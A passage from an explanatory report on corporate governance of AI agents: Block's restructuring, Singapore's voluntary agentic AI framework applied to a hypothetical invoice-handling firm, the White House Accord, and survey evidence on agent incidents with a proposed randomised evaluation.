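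Block had reasons besides AI to reorganise. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Dorsey planned to abolish separate business units and group employees by function, such as engineering or sales. Block had also grown to around 13,000 people during its fastest expansion, so it may have hired too many. It now sells Builderlab, a platform where people and agents work together, so it gains if other companies believe its account.

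Block kept growing for two quarters with about 40% fewer employees, and the cuts don't seem to have caused an obvious crisis. Drecksler (2026), in *Block rehires at least four employees after February layoffs*, found no sign that Block was rehiring on a large scale. But lost knowledge can take much longer than two quarters to cause trouble, and none of these figures measures bad decisions.

### Singapore's framework and the White House Accord

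Governments have mostly given companies advice about governing agents without telling them how to organise. Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government announcement, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA's four levels of human involvement come from this framework. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, it asks four things of organisations:

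| What the framework asks | What Tarnbrook might do |
|---|---|
| Assess and limit the risks beforehand | Decide whether an agent should handle invoices at all, and cap the payments it can approve |
| Make people meaningfully accountable | Name an owner with the time and authority to correct the agent |
| Use technical controls and processes | Start with one supplier, and keep monitoring after the agent is in use |
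| Help users act responsibly | Tell clerks what the agent can do, what data it can reach and what they still have to check |

The last row is less obvious than the others. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says that users should know the agent's abilities and their own responsibilities, and that companies should consider training users. Without this knowledge, a clerk might wrongly assume that the agent checks for duplicates, and so may not look for them.

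Singapore updated the framework in May. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the new version draws on comments from more than 60 companies and adds guidance on automation bias, agents' identities and control of changes. It also adds case studies from companies such as PwC, Tencent and Google. These are useful examples of how to apply the advice, but companies with the worst results are unlikely to have volunteered.

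Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, and that the framework covers agents they buy as well as those they build. A company could follow the framework with a central team, separate units or a central platform.

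The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, has a much narrower reach. ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines don't apply to businesses like Tarnbrook that only use agents.

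### Has any structure reduced errors?

These surveys cover whether a company has a certain role or control, or how confident its managers feel. None of them compares error rates between companies that govern their agents differently.

Economist Enterprise, with support from Rubrik, surveyed more than 800 decision-makers in nine countries whose organisations use agents, and asked about failures. AAP reports that 98% of the organisations had already had a disruptive incident involving an agent. That leaves only about 16 organisations without one, which is far too few to show what they did differently. A count of incidents per thousand tasks, with the cost of each incident, would be much more useful.

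Even that count could mislead, because better governance can make a company's record look worse. A company with good logs and a complete register will find incidents that a careless one misses. In HiddenLayer's survey, 31% of organisations did not know whether they had had an AI security breach in the past year. Large companies are also more likely to have both a central team and many agents, so central teams could appear to cause incidents that result from having more agents.

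A company moving to a central platform could run a fairer test by moving its units in a random order. Reviewers would score samples of work from every unit without knowing which had already moved. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, they would need to check about 2,300 decisions from units that had moved and another 2,300 from units that hadn't. At three minutes per decision, this would take 230 hours, or about six weeks of one clerk's time. They would actually need to check more decisions because errors cluster within teams, but a company with hundreds of agents could easily spare the time.
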